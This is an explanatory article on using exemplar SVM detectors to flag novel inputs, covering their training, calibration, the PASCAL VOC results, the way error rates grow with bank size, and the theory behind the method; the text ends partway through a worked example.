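# Detecting novel inputs with detectors trained on a single example

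## What a single-example detector is and what counts as a novel input

An exemplar detector is a classifier trained to distinguish one stored example, its exemplar, from a large body of other data. In *Ensemble of Exemplar-SVMs for Object Detection and Beyond*, Malisiewicz, Gupta and Efros (2011) used a collection of these detectors to find objects in photographs. A system with one detector for every object on its record could also use them to flag unfamiliar inputs. If none of them detects a match in a new image, the image may show something outside that record. An ordinary classifier can't flag such an image this way because it assigns every input to one of its training classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. Researchers have rarely tested exemplar detectors for this purpose, and much of the evidence on how well they would work comes from related methods.

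In October 2026 Digital Camera World's *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife* described a Ring home security camera in Britain that labelled a European badger as a skunk. The journalist suspected that the training data favoured American animals, though Ring had not confirmed this. If so, the camera had no label for badgers and used the closest one it had, when "unknown animal" would have been a better answer.

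Some wrong labels have other causes. In May 2026 Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reported an Australian user's complaint that cameras running Google's Gemini model labelled kangaroos as people and cats as raccoons. Cats are hardly new to such a model, and the same cameras did sometimes recognise kangaroos. From the labels alone, it can be hard to tell whether an animal is new to the model or familiar but badly recognised.

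### Features, a linear classifier and a background set

A detector usually works on a feature vector computed from each image rather than on raw pixels. The vector is a list of numbers that might record the edges in each part of the image or the internal activity of a neural network. Two images with similar vectors lie close together in feature space.

A linear classifier scores an input by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. The score is written w · x + b, where x is the feature vector, w the weights and b the constant. Inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. The margin is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training example. Training a support vector machine (SVM) finds the weights that make the margin as wide as possible, though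 most versions allow a few examples to fall within the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty for each. An exemplar SVM is a linear SVM trained on a single positive example and a background set of negative examples.

For example, suppose there are two features, the exemplar is at (3, 3), and the background set is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score with the widest margin is 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 1.4, which gives the exemplar +1 and the two nearest background points −1. With a threshold of zero, the detector fires on a new input at (3, 2), which scores 0.6, but not on one at (1, 1), which scores −0.6.

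Real background sets are far larger. In *Exemplar-SVMs for Visual Object Detection, Label Transfer and Image Retrieval*, Malisiewicz, Shrivastava and colleagues describe detectors with one positive example and millions of negatives. They note that the boundary depends largely on what the exemplar "is not", and that the exemplar need not get the highest score. In the toy case, an input at (10, 10), far from all the training data, scores 6.6. This is worrying in a novelty detector. In *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) warn that classifiers which measure confidence by distance from a boundary will accept such remote inputs with high confidence.

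### Two uses with opposite readings

Exemplar detectors can serve novelty detection in two ways, and a confident detector means opposite things in them.

A fixed bank is a stored collection of detectors for known inputs, all trained before the system goes into use. Each detector scores the new input, and the system keeps the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold, the input counts as known; otherwise, it counts as novel. Because the detectors are trained separately, one detector's raw scores may run higher than another's, so the designer must calibrate the scores, by rescaling or thresholding them, before comparing them.

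The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues follows the same rule but is not an exemplar SVM. It fits one model to each stored example, using the distances to nearby examples of other classes, and returns "unknown" when no class reaches the threshold. Its scores fall with distance from the stored example in every direction, so it would reject the input at (10, 10). A memory bank is a simpler method that stores the feature vectors of known inputs and measures how far new ones are from them, without a classifier for each example.

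An input-fitted detector reverses the roles by training a new classifier for each new input, with that input as the positive example and stored data as the negatives. If the stored data contain near-copies of the input, the classifier cannot separate them from it with confidence, and the input counts as familiar. *EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program was rewarded for reaching situations that a classifier could easily tell apart from those the program had already visited.

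| | Fixed bank | Input-fitted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | A stored, known input | The new input |
| Negative examples | The background set | Stored data |
| Time of training | Before use | Afresh for each input |
| A confident detector means | Known | Novel |

The two methods can disagree about the same input. The one-detector bank accepts an input at (10, 10) with a score of 6.6. But if (10, 10) is the positive example and the four original points are the negatives, the widest margin is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 for an input at (3.2, 3), right beside the stored exemplar. By that measure, (10, 10) is clearly novel. A good result for one method is therefore weak evidence for the other.

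A classifier trained on the current input can have a purpose other than detecting novelty. Malisiewicz, Shrivastava and colleagues also describe an image search that treats the query picture as the exemplar and tens of thousands of random Flickr photographs as the background set. The search uses the resulting weights to rank other images by their similarity to the query and does not test whether the query itself is new.

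### Novelty, anomaly, open-set and out-of-distribution detection

Several research fields study inputs that a system should not treat as familiar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates these fields as follows.

*Anomaly detection* defines what is normal and looks for any departure from it, such as a scratch on a factory part or an object of the wrong kind. It treats the normal data as one group. In *Identifying the Unknown*, for instance, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) trained a network on 7,500 images of a robot's empty table so that any object placed there later would show up as an anomaly.

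*Novelty detection* means finding inputs that fall into none of the training categories. People often use it to study the new inputs or learn from them, whereas people who use anomaly detection tend to suspect a fault or fraud.

*Open-set recognition* adds a second duty. The system must reject inputs from unknown classes and also name the known classes correctly.

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* identifies inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Many benchmarks count only inputs from unknown classes as OOD, which makes the task very similar to open-set recognition. But open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers treat one dataset as known and draw the unknown inputs from others.

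Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) divide the field differently in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. They illustrate their terms with horses. A zebra is an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier, and a breed missing from the training data is a novelty. A picture of a flower shown to an animal classifier is an OOD input. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the new breed would not be novel to a system whose training category was simply "horse". A reported success at "novelty detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the experimenters labelled as novel.

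### New things and new appearances

Much of that labelling depends on whether the change is a semantic shift or a covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system trained on cars and pedestrians that encounters a kangaroo crossing the road. Covariate shift is a change in how a known class appears, such as when a household robot that has stored side views of a chair sees the same chair from below. The label "chair" is still correct, but the features may be nothing like the stored ones.

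Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift by which probability distributions change. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the distribution of labels, P(Y), does not. Under semantic shift, P(Y) changes, and P(X) changes with it. Some cases are hard to place, such as Li and colleagues' example of a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, which belongs to a known class but has a part that was absent from the training data.

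A fixed bank has no separate signal for the two kinds of change, so if none of its detectors responds to the kangaroo or to the underside of the chair, its output is the same for both. Whether flagging the chair is a mistake depends on the task, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using graphs, which are data made of nodes and links. A graph of a known class from a new source counts as known if the goal is to find new classes, but as OOD if the goal is to find data from new sources.

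Large pretrained models make "known" even harder to define. Vision-language models learn from huge collections of captioned images and can recognise many things that appear on no list of training classes. *OODBench* (2026) argues that category-based definitions of OOD are inadequate for these models. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the boundary separately for each model. They count a concept as recognised in an image if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold set from that model's scores on 2,000 reference images. Across 37 models and 30,752 test images, the recognition rate ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, so an object that is novel to one model is often familiar to another.

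A fixed bank has a definite record in its stored examples, but whether an input counts as novel still depends on the features. When a chair is seen from below, its detector may fire if the feature extractor places that view close to the stored side view. The chair may look new if the two views are placed far apart.

### Two errors and two measures

A detector can miss a novel input, as when a camera accepts a badger as a skunk, or flag a familiar one, as when a robot stops at the underside of a chair it already knows. With a fixed bank of detectors, raising the score required to accept an input reduces missed novel inputs but increases false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse.

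Two common measures summarise this trade. Both start from a novelty score, which is higher for inputs that look less familiar. For a fixed bank, the highest detector score with its sign reversed will do. Take six invented images from a garden camera, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Image | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Known | 0.1 |
| Dog | Known | 0.2 |
| Fox, seen from above | Known | 0.6 |
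| Badger | Novel | 0.4 |
| Hedgehog | Novel | 0.5 |
| Deer | Novel | 0.9 |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. The table gives nine pairs of one novel and one known image. The badger and the hedgehog each score higher than the cat and the dog but lower than the fox, a known animal at an unfamiliar angle. The deer scores higher than all three known animals. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

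AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, then measures the share of novel inputs it wrongly accepts, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". "Positive" here means "known", so a false positive is a novel input accepted as known. With only three known images, the detector must accept all of them, so the threshold must be 0.6. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the badger and the hedgehog, two of the three novel images, so FPR95 is 2/3, or about 67%.

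Some papers reverse the measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. On the garden images this version gives 33%, because catching the badger at 0.4 also means flagging the fox. The other version, which has the same name, gives 67% on the same scores. A detector with no information gets about 95% on either version.

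A detector's AUROC can also look respectable even when the detector works badly at the chosen threshold. Cai and colleagues tested methods unrelated to exemplar detectors on artificial graphs. One detector had an AUROC of 61.1%, but it accepted 91.6% of the novel nodes when they set its threshold to accept 95% of the known ones.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how often novel inputs occur, which neither measure includes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images from the garden camera show an unknown animal, and the detector accepts 95% of the other 990. It then raises about 50 false alarms, so even if it detects all 10 unknown animals, about five in six of its alarms are false.

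## How exemplar support vector machines are trained, and what the detection experiments showed

Malisiewicz and colleagues designed exemplar SVMs to find buses, horses and other familiar objects in photographs. A fixed bank of the same detectors could be used unchanged for novelty detection, so their training and calibration would affect which inputs the bank accepted as known. Malisiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Exemplar-based Representations for Object Detection, Association and Beyond* (2011), gives the fullest account of the method.

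### The template and the objective

Each exemplar is an object that an annotator has marked with a rectangle, called a bounding box. The system describes the contents of the box with a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a grid of cells that each record the strength and direction of nearby edges. A typical grid has about 100 cells with 31 numbers in each, which gives about 3,100 features. The grid has the same proportions as the object, so it is long and low for a train seen from the side. It is also rigid, so its cells can't shift to fit an object in a different pose.

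To search a new photograph, the system applies the template to windows at many positions and scales. A picture of about 300 by 400 pixels has some 20,000 windows, and the detector computes a score, w · x + b, for each.

Training finds the w and b that minimise

‖w‖² + C₁ h(w · x_E + b) + C₂ Σ h(−w · x − b)

where x_E is the exemplar, the sum runs over the background windows x, and h(z) = max(0, 1 − z). The first term is the sum of the squared weights, and keeping it small widens the margin. The function h is the hinge loss. It makes the exemplar cost nothing if it scores +1 or more, and a background window cost nothing if it scores −1 or less. Beyond those limits the cost grows in proportion to the shortfall. Malisiewicz set C₁ to 0.5 and C₂ to 0.01, so a given shortfall costs 50 times as much on the exemplar as on one background window. With equal costs, the sheer number of negatives could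 outweigh the single positive.

### Mining hard negatives

The background windows for a bus detector come from images that contain no buses. A few thousand images supply millions of windows, too many to handle at once, but most of them score below −1 and so add nothing to the objective.

Hard-negative mining takes advantage of this by first training a detector on a small set of background windows. The program then runs the detector over more background images, adds the windows that score too high, retrains on the enlarged set, and repeats the search. For each exemplar, Malisiewicz made one pass over at most 2,500 images, which took about 30 minutes on one processor. The 12,608 detectors in his main experiment therefore needed roughly 6,300 processor-hours, but each detector trains independently, so he could spread the work over more than 200 machines.

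### Why one positive example can be enough

One example seems far too little to set 3,100 weights. The solution to the objective shows where the rest of the information comes from. It has the form

w = a(x_E − m)

where a is a positive number and m is a weighted average of the hard negatives. In the earlier toy case, the exemplar was at (3, 3) and the two nearest background points averaged (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (2.5, 2.5), and multiplying it by 0.16 gives the weights 0.4 and 0.4. Features that the exemplar shares with its hard negatives largely cancel out, while those that set it apart keep large weights. When Malisiewicz trained a detector on a bicycle standing in snow, the weights concentrated on the edges of the bicycle.

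The detector also has a modest job. It needs to respond only to objects that look much like its exemplar, and other detectors in the bank can cover the rest of the class. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has little room to fit accidents of the data, and the many negatives restrict it further. (The objective can even be recast as a one-class problem.)

Negative examples also seem to matter for other kinds of model. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could learn a visual concept from a few example images. An image of a camel with a feathery texture could be an example of the camel shape or of the texture. Adding a horse with the same texture as a negative example rules out the texture and leaves the shape. The models scored at most 0.58 when they had only the positive example or only the negatives, and improved only when they had both.

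*Signals and Queries* (2026) describes a more closely related method that fits a small linear classifier for each item an AI agent might need to retrieve, using features from a fixed network. Better positive examples alone gave almost no improvement, and nearly all the gains came with mined hard negatives. Each item had several positives, so this result supports using hard negatives more than training on a single positive.

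### Calibrating and pooling the detectors

The detectors are trained separately, so the system must calibrate them before comparing their scores. A common method fits a curve that turns each detector's scores into probabilities, using held-out positive and negative examples. But it isn't obvious which held-out images are positives for an exemplar detector. Malisiewicz argued that if the exemplar is a train seen from the front, only other frontal views of similar trains should count as positives.

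Nobody had labelled the images that finely, so he let each detector's scores select its positives. He ran the detector on validation images and kept the windows that scored above −1. He measured how well each one matched an annotated box by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Windows with an overlap above 0.5 became positives and those below 0.2 became negatives. He then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

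calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − β)))

Here β is the raw score that becomes 0.5, and α controls the steepness of the curve. A detector with many wrong matches gets a high β, so it needs a higher raw score than other detectors to reach 0.5.

Calibration works well for finding common objects, but it could be a problem in a novelty detector. An exemplar of a rare object or an odd view may have no true match in the validation images. Calibration would then suppress it because all its detections were errors, even though it may be the bank's only record of that object.

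The last step combines the detectors' scores. For each detection, the system finds every exemplar with a detection that overlaps it by more than half, takes the highest score from each, and computes a weighted sum. The weights come from a table of how often each pair of exemplars correctly detected an object together in the training images. A response from one bus detector counts for more when the detectors that were often correct alongside it also respond. The system then discards weaker detections that overlap a stronger one.

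### Results on PASCAL VOC 2007

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects from 20 classes. Malisiewicz trained a detector for each of 12,608 exemplars from 5,011 images and tested the detectors together on 4,952 other images. A detection counted as correct if it had the right class and overlapped the annotated box by at least half.

The experiments measured average precision, which is high when a system finds the objects of a class and ranks few false detections above them. A perfect system scores 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over the 20 classes.

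| Method | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.039 |
| Nearest neighbour, calibrated | 0.110 |
| Learned distance function, calibrated | 0.155 |
| Exemplar SVMs, uncalibrated | 0.150 |
| Exemplar SVMs, calibrated | 0.198 |
| Exemplar SVMs with pooling (full system) | 0.227 |
| One rigid template per class | 0.097 |
| Deformable part-based model | 0.266 |

The nearest-neighbour method used no negatives in training and compared windows with the exemplar's HOG features after subtracting their mean. Training against negatives, as exemplar SVMs do, raised the score from 0.110 to 0.198 when both methods were calibrated.

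The learned distance function comes from *Recognition by Association via Learning Per-exemplar Distances* (2008), in which Malisiewicz and Efros learned how much shape, colour, texture and position should count when comparing an input with each exemplar. The 2011 version used HOG features and a single positive, like the exemplar SVM, but its score had to be highest at the exemplar. Malisiewicz found that this constraint hurt detection. The constraint might help a novelty detector, though, because it prevents an input far beyond the exemplar from scoring higher than the exemplar, as happened in the toy case.

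A single rigid template for a whole class did badly because it had to fit, for example, buses seen from every side. The part-based model, whose parts can shift, did best. The exemplar system scored 0.227, about 15% below the part-based model's 0.266, though the paper's abstract describes it as "on par" with that model.

These scores measure how well the systems find known classes. A false detection lowers average precision whether it falls on a patch of wall, an object of another known class or something outside the 20 classes, so the scores don't measure how often the bank would accept an unknown object. The experiment also didn't test whether the bank could identify an input as novel.

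These results are from 2011, and object detection has improved greatly since. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) reported 0.789 on the same benchmark with a neural network whose training also focused on hard examples.

### How much data the detectors need

Malisiewicz varied the number of background images on six of the classes. With pooling, mAP rose from 0.194 with 25 images to 0.246 with 250. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 images raised it only from 0.276 to 0.281, so most of the gain came from the first few hundred images.

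For several classes, he also ranked the exemplars by how well they had performed in calibration, then added them to the bank one at a time. Performance levelled off once about half had been added. Discarding the rest would speed up the system but would be risky for novelty detection, because average precision hardly changes when the bank loses an exemplar that covers a rare view.

Another experiment allowed the background set to include the exemplar's class, so a bus detector could have other buses among its negatives. According to the thesis, mAP fell from 0.227 to 0.195, a drop of 3.2 percentage points, or about 14% of the original score. Malisiewicz and colleagues later described this as a 3.2% drop. Without pooling, the calibrated detectors' mAP fell from 0.198 to 0.142, or about 28%.

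The damage matters when building a bank of detectors from unlabelled data, because it is hard to keep examples similar to the exemplar out of its background set without labels. This test still used labels for calibration and pooling, so a bank built without any labels could do worse.

### Calibrating all the detectors together

The sigmoid method treats each detector separately, although the final decision depends on the highest score in the bank. It also selects each detector's positives by applying a fixed cut-off to raw scores, the very scores that calibration is supposed to correct. Modolo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2015), in *Joint calibration of Ensemble of Exemplar SVMs*, set all the thresholds at once instead. Their rule has two parts:

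- At least one detector must fire on every positive window in the training data.
- Subject to that, as few negative windows as possible should make any detector fire.

Suppose a bank has two chair detectors and three known chairs. Detector A scores the first two chairs 0.9 and 0.7, higher than any negative, so it can cover both without accepting any negatives. The third chair, seen from below, scores only 0.1 on A and 0.4 on B. Lowering A's threshold far enough to cover it would let in four negatives, while lowering B's would let in two, so the joint method lowers B's.

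Many detectors and windows give an enormous number of possible combinations. The search algorithm takes each positive window in turn and tries each detector as the one responsible for it. Lowering a threshold can never reduce the number of false positives, so the algorithm can abandon any partial solution that already has as many false positives as the best complete solution found so far. It starts with the hardest positives, which exposes bad solutions early. In one problem with 100 detectors, this ordering cut the search from two hours to about two minutes. The exact method can handle about 200 detectors and 4,000 positive windows in a few hours. For larger banks, Modolo and colleagues stopped the search early and used the best solution so far.

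They tested the method on ten classes from the 2014 ImageNet detection challenge, with between 30 and 140 exemplar SVMs per class. The features came from a convolutional neural network instead of HOG. Thresholds that covered every positive training window covered 92.2% of positive test windows on average. The researchers then counted how many of a million negative windows each method accepted when it accepted that same share of positives:

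| Method | Negatives accepted, per million |
|---|---|
| Exemplar SVMs, uncalibrated | 195,000 |
| Exemplar SVMs, separate sigmoids | 80,000 |
| Exemplar SVMs, calibrated on negatives alone | 65,000 |
| Exemplar SVMs, joint thresholds | 57,000 |
| One linear SVM per class | 341,000 |

This measure resembles FPR95, but with the threshold set to accept about 92% of known windows instead of 95%. At that setting, the jointly calibrated bank wrongly accepted 5.7% of negatives, compared with 34% for a single classifier per class. This is encouraging for a fixed bank, but the negatives were random windows, which could include background and badly framed parts of known objects. An unfamiliar animal in the middle of the frame may be much harder to reject.

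The same experiments gave less favourable results on ordinary object detection. Joint calibration, with a sigmoid fitted afterwards, raised mAP from 0.273 to 0.306, but one linear SVM per class reached 0.370. With HOG features, the exemplar bank had easily beaten a single template. Modolo and colleagues attributed the reversal to the neural network's features, which make it easier for one linear boundary to separate a whole class from everything else. Features mattered far more than calibration on PASCAL VOC 2007, where the neural network features raised the mAP of exemplar SVMs from 0.198 to 0.408 and joint calibration added a further 0.019.

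### What full coverage costs a novelty detector

The joint method must accept every known input, meaning every positive window in its training data, however many negatives it also accepts. It has no requirement to reject unknown inputs. In the two-detector example, the bank accepts two negatives only to cover the chair seen from below. Without that chair in the training data, B's threshold could stay high and the bank would accept no negatives.

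One badly lit or half-hidden example can do the same to a large bank. The experiment also used a separate bank for each of the ten classes. A novelty detector would pool these banks and accept any input that at least one of them accepts. The baseball detectors alone accepted 18% of their negatives.

Reversing the priorities would make more sense for a system that must reject unknowns. The designer would set the maximum share of negatives the bank may accept, then cover as many known examples as possible within that limit. Some known objects would go uncovered and cause false alarms. Whether that is better depends on the job. A false alarm from a garden camera does little harm, but a robot that stops for every oddly placed chair may be useless.

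The Extreme Value Machine comes closer to this second approach. As *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) explains, it bases each stored example's margin on half the distance to the nearest example of another class. It doesn't widen a margin to include a distant example of the same class.

Exemplar SVMs can also be calibrated from negatives alone. Gronát, Obozinski and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and calibrating per-location classifiers for visual place recognition*, trained a detector for each location in a collection of street photographs. They often had only one picture of a place, which they used for training, so they had no positives left to fit a sigmoid. Instead, they replaced each raw score with the share of negative images that scored lower on the same detector. A calibrated score of 0.99 then means, for every detector, that the input scored higher than 99%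 of the negatives.

This lets the designer directly control how often each detector fires on background images, but not how often the whole bank does.

### How the size of the bank changes the error rate

Every detector added to a fixed bank gives an unknown input another chance of being accepted. If each of n detectors independently fires on an unknown input with probability 0.0001, the probability that at least one fires is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

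| Detectors in the bank | Unknown inputs accepted | Rate per detector needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.00005 |
| 12,608 | 72% | 0.000004 |

With as many detectors as Malisiewicz used, the bank would accept about 72% of unknown inputs, even though each detector wrongly accepts only one in 10,000. To keep the total to 5%, each detector would have to accept no more than about one unknown input in 250,000.

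The 72% is only an illustration, because real detectors are not independent. Detectors trained on similar buses tend to fire on the same windows, and the pooling step relies on this. If the 12,608 detectors formed groups of 100 that always fired together, the bank would behave like 126 independent detectors and accept only about 1.3% of unknown inputs. A real bank's rate may lie anywhere between 1.3% and 72%, and it can only be found by testing the bank on unknown inputs. The limit of 0.000004 per detector is safe in either case, because the chance that at least one detector fires can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

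The calculation also assumes that the system tests only one window. If it searches a whole photograph for a match, running 12,608 detectors on 20,000 windows takes about 250 million comparisons. At an error rate of 0.0001, about 25,000 would be false matches on average, although many would come from overlapping windows on the same spot.

In 2014 Aubry, Maturana and colleagues, in *Seeing 3D chairs*, used that same error rate with a much larger bank. They built more than 800,000 detectors for parts of chairs, each from a single image patch, using a formula instead of SVM training. They set each detector to fire on 0.01% of 200,000 patches from images without chairs. At that rate, an average patch without a chair would set off about 80 detectors. The system worked despite this because it added up the responses of several parts from the same view of a chair, in roughly the right arrangement,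 so a stray response from one part had little effect. In a bank that accepts an input based on its single highest score, one stray response can be enough for the input to be accepted.

Stricter thresholds are also hard to set accurately. At a false-positive rate of 0.000004, fewer than one of Aubry and colleagues' 200,000 patches would exceed the threshold on average, so a designer would need millions of negatives to estimate the threshold well. Even then, the estimate would hold only for inputs like those negatives, so a skunk detector that almost never fires on random patches of lawn may still fire on a badger.

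## What theory says a fixed bank measures

A designer needs to know what a bank's scores measure to predict how it will treat inputs unlike its background images. Kobayashi (2015) showed in *Three Viewpoints Toward Exemplar SVM* that training an exemplar SVM finds the gap between the exemplar and the background set. The detector scores a new input by how far it lies along the direction of that gap, not by how close it is to the exemplar.

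### Three descriptions of one detector

Let x be the exemplar, u₁ to u_N the background examples, and z a new input. Training an SVM gives weights of the form

w = α₀x − Σ αᵢuᵢ

Each α is zero or positive, and it is zero for any example that scores beyond its limit of +1 or −1. The αᵢ of the background examples add up to α₀, and none can exceed a cap that depends on the penalty for errors on the background.

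Dividing each αᵢ by α₀ gives fractions that add up to 1. They define the weighted average of hard negatives described earlier. If p is that average, then w = α₀(x − p). An equivalent form of the training problem, called its dual, is to minimise

½ α₀² ‖x − p‖² − 2α₀

Once α₀ has its best value, only the distance between x and p is left to reduce, so training finds the average closest to the exemplar. All possible averages together form the convex hull of the background set, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Training therefore projects the exemplar onto the hull, and the weight vector points from the projection to the exemplar.

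In the earlier toy case, the hull is the triangle formed by the three background points. The point in it closest to the exemplar is (0.5, 0.5), the same average that gave the weights.

Kobayashi's other description uses the one-class SVM, which learns from examples of a single kind. Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues explain in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* that it looks for the flat boundary that separates those examples by the widest margin from the origin, the point where every feature is zero. Finding that boundary means finding the shortest line from the origin to the hull of the examples. Subtracting the exemplar x from every background example makes the exemplar the origin, so the shortest line is again the one between x and p. Up to scale, an exemplar SVM is therefore a one-class SVM fitted to the background set with the exemplar as its origin.

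Almost everything in the detector therefore describes the background. The exemplar contributes a single point, which gives no information about how much the object can change and still be the same object.

The equivalence covers the direction of the weights but not the threshold. In the toy case, the original SVM puts its boundary halfway between the exemplar and the hull, while Kobayashi puts it at the edge of the hull. The original detector rejects an input at (1, 1) with a score of −0.6, but Kobayashi's accepts it.

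### One parameter instead of two

The original objective has separate penalties for errors on the exemplar and on the background, and both need tuning. In Kobayashi's version, one parameter, C, replaces them. C is the largest fraction that any background example can contribute to p. Since the N fractions add up to 1, C must lie between 1/N and 1, and at least 1/C examples must contribute.

With C = 1, p can be anywhere in the hull, even at a single background example. Lowering C shrinks the available part of the hull towards its centre, because p must average over more examples. Malisiewicz penalised a shortfall on the exemplar 50 times as heavily as one on a background window, which corresponds to a C of at least 0.02. At exactly 0.02, p averages at least 50 windows.

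Kobayashi recommends C = 1 when the background set contains nothing from the exemplar's class. If it might, a low C limits the damage by preventing a few near-copies of the exemplar from making up the whole average. He tested this on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, by replacing each image's features with the weights of its own exemplar SVM and training an ordinary classifier on those weights. Each SVM's negatives included about 60 images of the exemplar's class. Accuracy was 53.8% with C = 1/60 and 57.7% with C = 1/480. The untransformed features gave 57.4%, so a low C mostly undid the harm. The test didn't involve novel inputs, but a low C might also protect a bank built from unlabelled data.

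### An exemplar inside the hull

If the exemplar lies inside the hull and C = 1, the closest point of the hull is the exemplar itself. The difference x − p and all the weights are then zero, so the detector gives every input the same score.

A lower C can move the available part of the hull away from the exemplar and make the weights nonzero again, but these weights may be worse than none. Suppose the toy exemplar is at (0.2, 0.2), inside the triangle. With C = 1/3, p must be the mean of the three background points, about (0.33, 0.33), so the weights point towards the background point at (0, 0), which now scores higher than the exemplar.

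This should be rare with many features. *A Gaussian Approximation of Feature Space for Fast Image Similarity* (Gharbi, Malisiewicz and colleagues, 2012) computed HOG features for 10,000 random images at several resolutions and counted how many images a flat boundary could separate from all the others. With 125 or more features, it could separate every one. In high-dimensional space, most of the volume is far from the centre, so nearly every point of a data cloud lies at its edge. A background set of millions of windows fills more of the space than 10,000 images do, but a typical exemplar template also has far more features, about 3,100. Separation may still be narrow. If the background contains a near-copy of the exemplar, the line from p to x is very short and may reflect little more than image noise.

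### From training to a formula

At the other extreme, C = 1/N gives every background example the same weight. Then p is simply m, the mean of the whole background set, and training reduces to a subtraction:

w = x − m

This detector works badly on HOG features. Hariharan, Malik and Ramanan (2012), in *Discriminative Decorrelation for Clustering and Classification*, tried the same subtraction on pedestrian detection, using the average of several positive examples in place of x. Its average precision was under 10%, compared with 79.66% for an SVM. One extra step raised it to 75.10%:

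w = S⁻¹(x − m)

Here S is the scatter matrix of the background, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to features that vary a lot and to those that can be predicted from their neighbours. For example, a long fence produces strong edges in many adjacent cells of a HOG grid, and these can outweigh the edges of a bicycle standing in front of it. But the formula gives the fence little weight, because once one cell contains a piece of fence, the next cell adds little information.

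The formula comes from linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. This method models two classes as normal distributions with the same shape and finds the best boundary between them. For an exemplar detector, one distribution is centred on the exemplar and the other on the background mean. Both use the shape of the background distribution, since a single example isn't enough to estimate one. In effect, the model assumes that views of the exemplar's object vary in the same way as random patches of photographs.

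Gharbi and colleagues derived the same formula from geometry. In their account, an exemplar SVM finds the direction perpendicular to the surface of the background cloud at the exemplar, and for a bell-shaped cloud that direction is S⁻¹(x − m). They also showed that an SVM has almost the same solution, with a few terms added to S, if it uses squared penalties, weights the exemplar and the background equally, and strongly penalizes large weights.

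Using the formula takes far less computation than training. S and m need computing only once, and Hariharan and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 unlabelled photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, their calibrated detectors reached an mAP of 0.191, close to the 0.198 of calibrated exemplar SVMs. Gharbi and colleagues cut the time for one detector from more than ten minutes to one second. With pooling, however, their mAP was 0.172, compared with 0.195 for exemplar SVMs trained on the same negatives. Aubry and colleagues also used the formula for their 800,000 chair-part detectors, and Barz, Rodner and colleagues applied it to features from neural networks in *Fast Learning and Prediction for Object Detection using Whitened CNN Features* (2017).

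### A bank of these detectors is a search by inner product

The formula becomes simpler after whitening, which shifts and rescales the features so that the background has a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation. Write x̂ for the whitened exemplar and ẑ for the whitened input. The detector's score, measured from the background mean, is then

w · (z − m) = x̂ · ẑ

This is the inner product of the two vectors. A bank that takes its highest score therefore performs a nearest-neighbour search over the stored exemplars, with the inner product as the measure of similarity. Storing the whitened exemplars would give the same output without any classifiers, so this kind of bank is very close to a memory bank.

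A memory bank normally uses distance, however. Ordinary distance after whitening is called Mahalanobis distance, and many practical detectors rely on it. The two measures are related as follows:

x̂ · ẑ = ½ (‖x̂‖² + ‖ẑ‖² − ‖x̂ − ẑ‖²)

The last term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the exemplar and the input. The score correctly rises as this distance shrinks, but it also rises with ‖ẑ‖², the squared distance of the input from the background mean. An input that is unlike the background therefore gets a higher score even if it is no closer to the exemplar, and in a fixed bank a high score means the input is known.

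If linear discriminant analysis treats the two clouds as equally likely, it also gives each detector a constant, −½‖x̂‖². The score is then half of what remains after subtracting the input's squared distance to the exemplar from its squared distance to the background mean, so the detector with the highest score is always the one whose exemplar is nearest to the input. But a detector still fires on any input that is closer to its exemplar than to the background mean, however far the input is from both.

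### A familiar object rejected and an unrelated one accepted

An example with two features shows the consequences. Suppose the background mean is (0, 0) and the features are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.25, so S = diag(4, 0.25). The exemplar is at (2, 1). Dividing each of its coordinates by the corresponding variance gives the weights, w = (0.5, 4). Whitening divides each feature by its standard deviation, which is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

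| Input | Features | Whitened | Score | Cosine similarity | Distance to exemplar |
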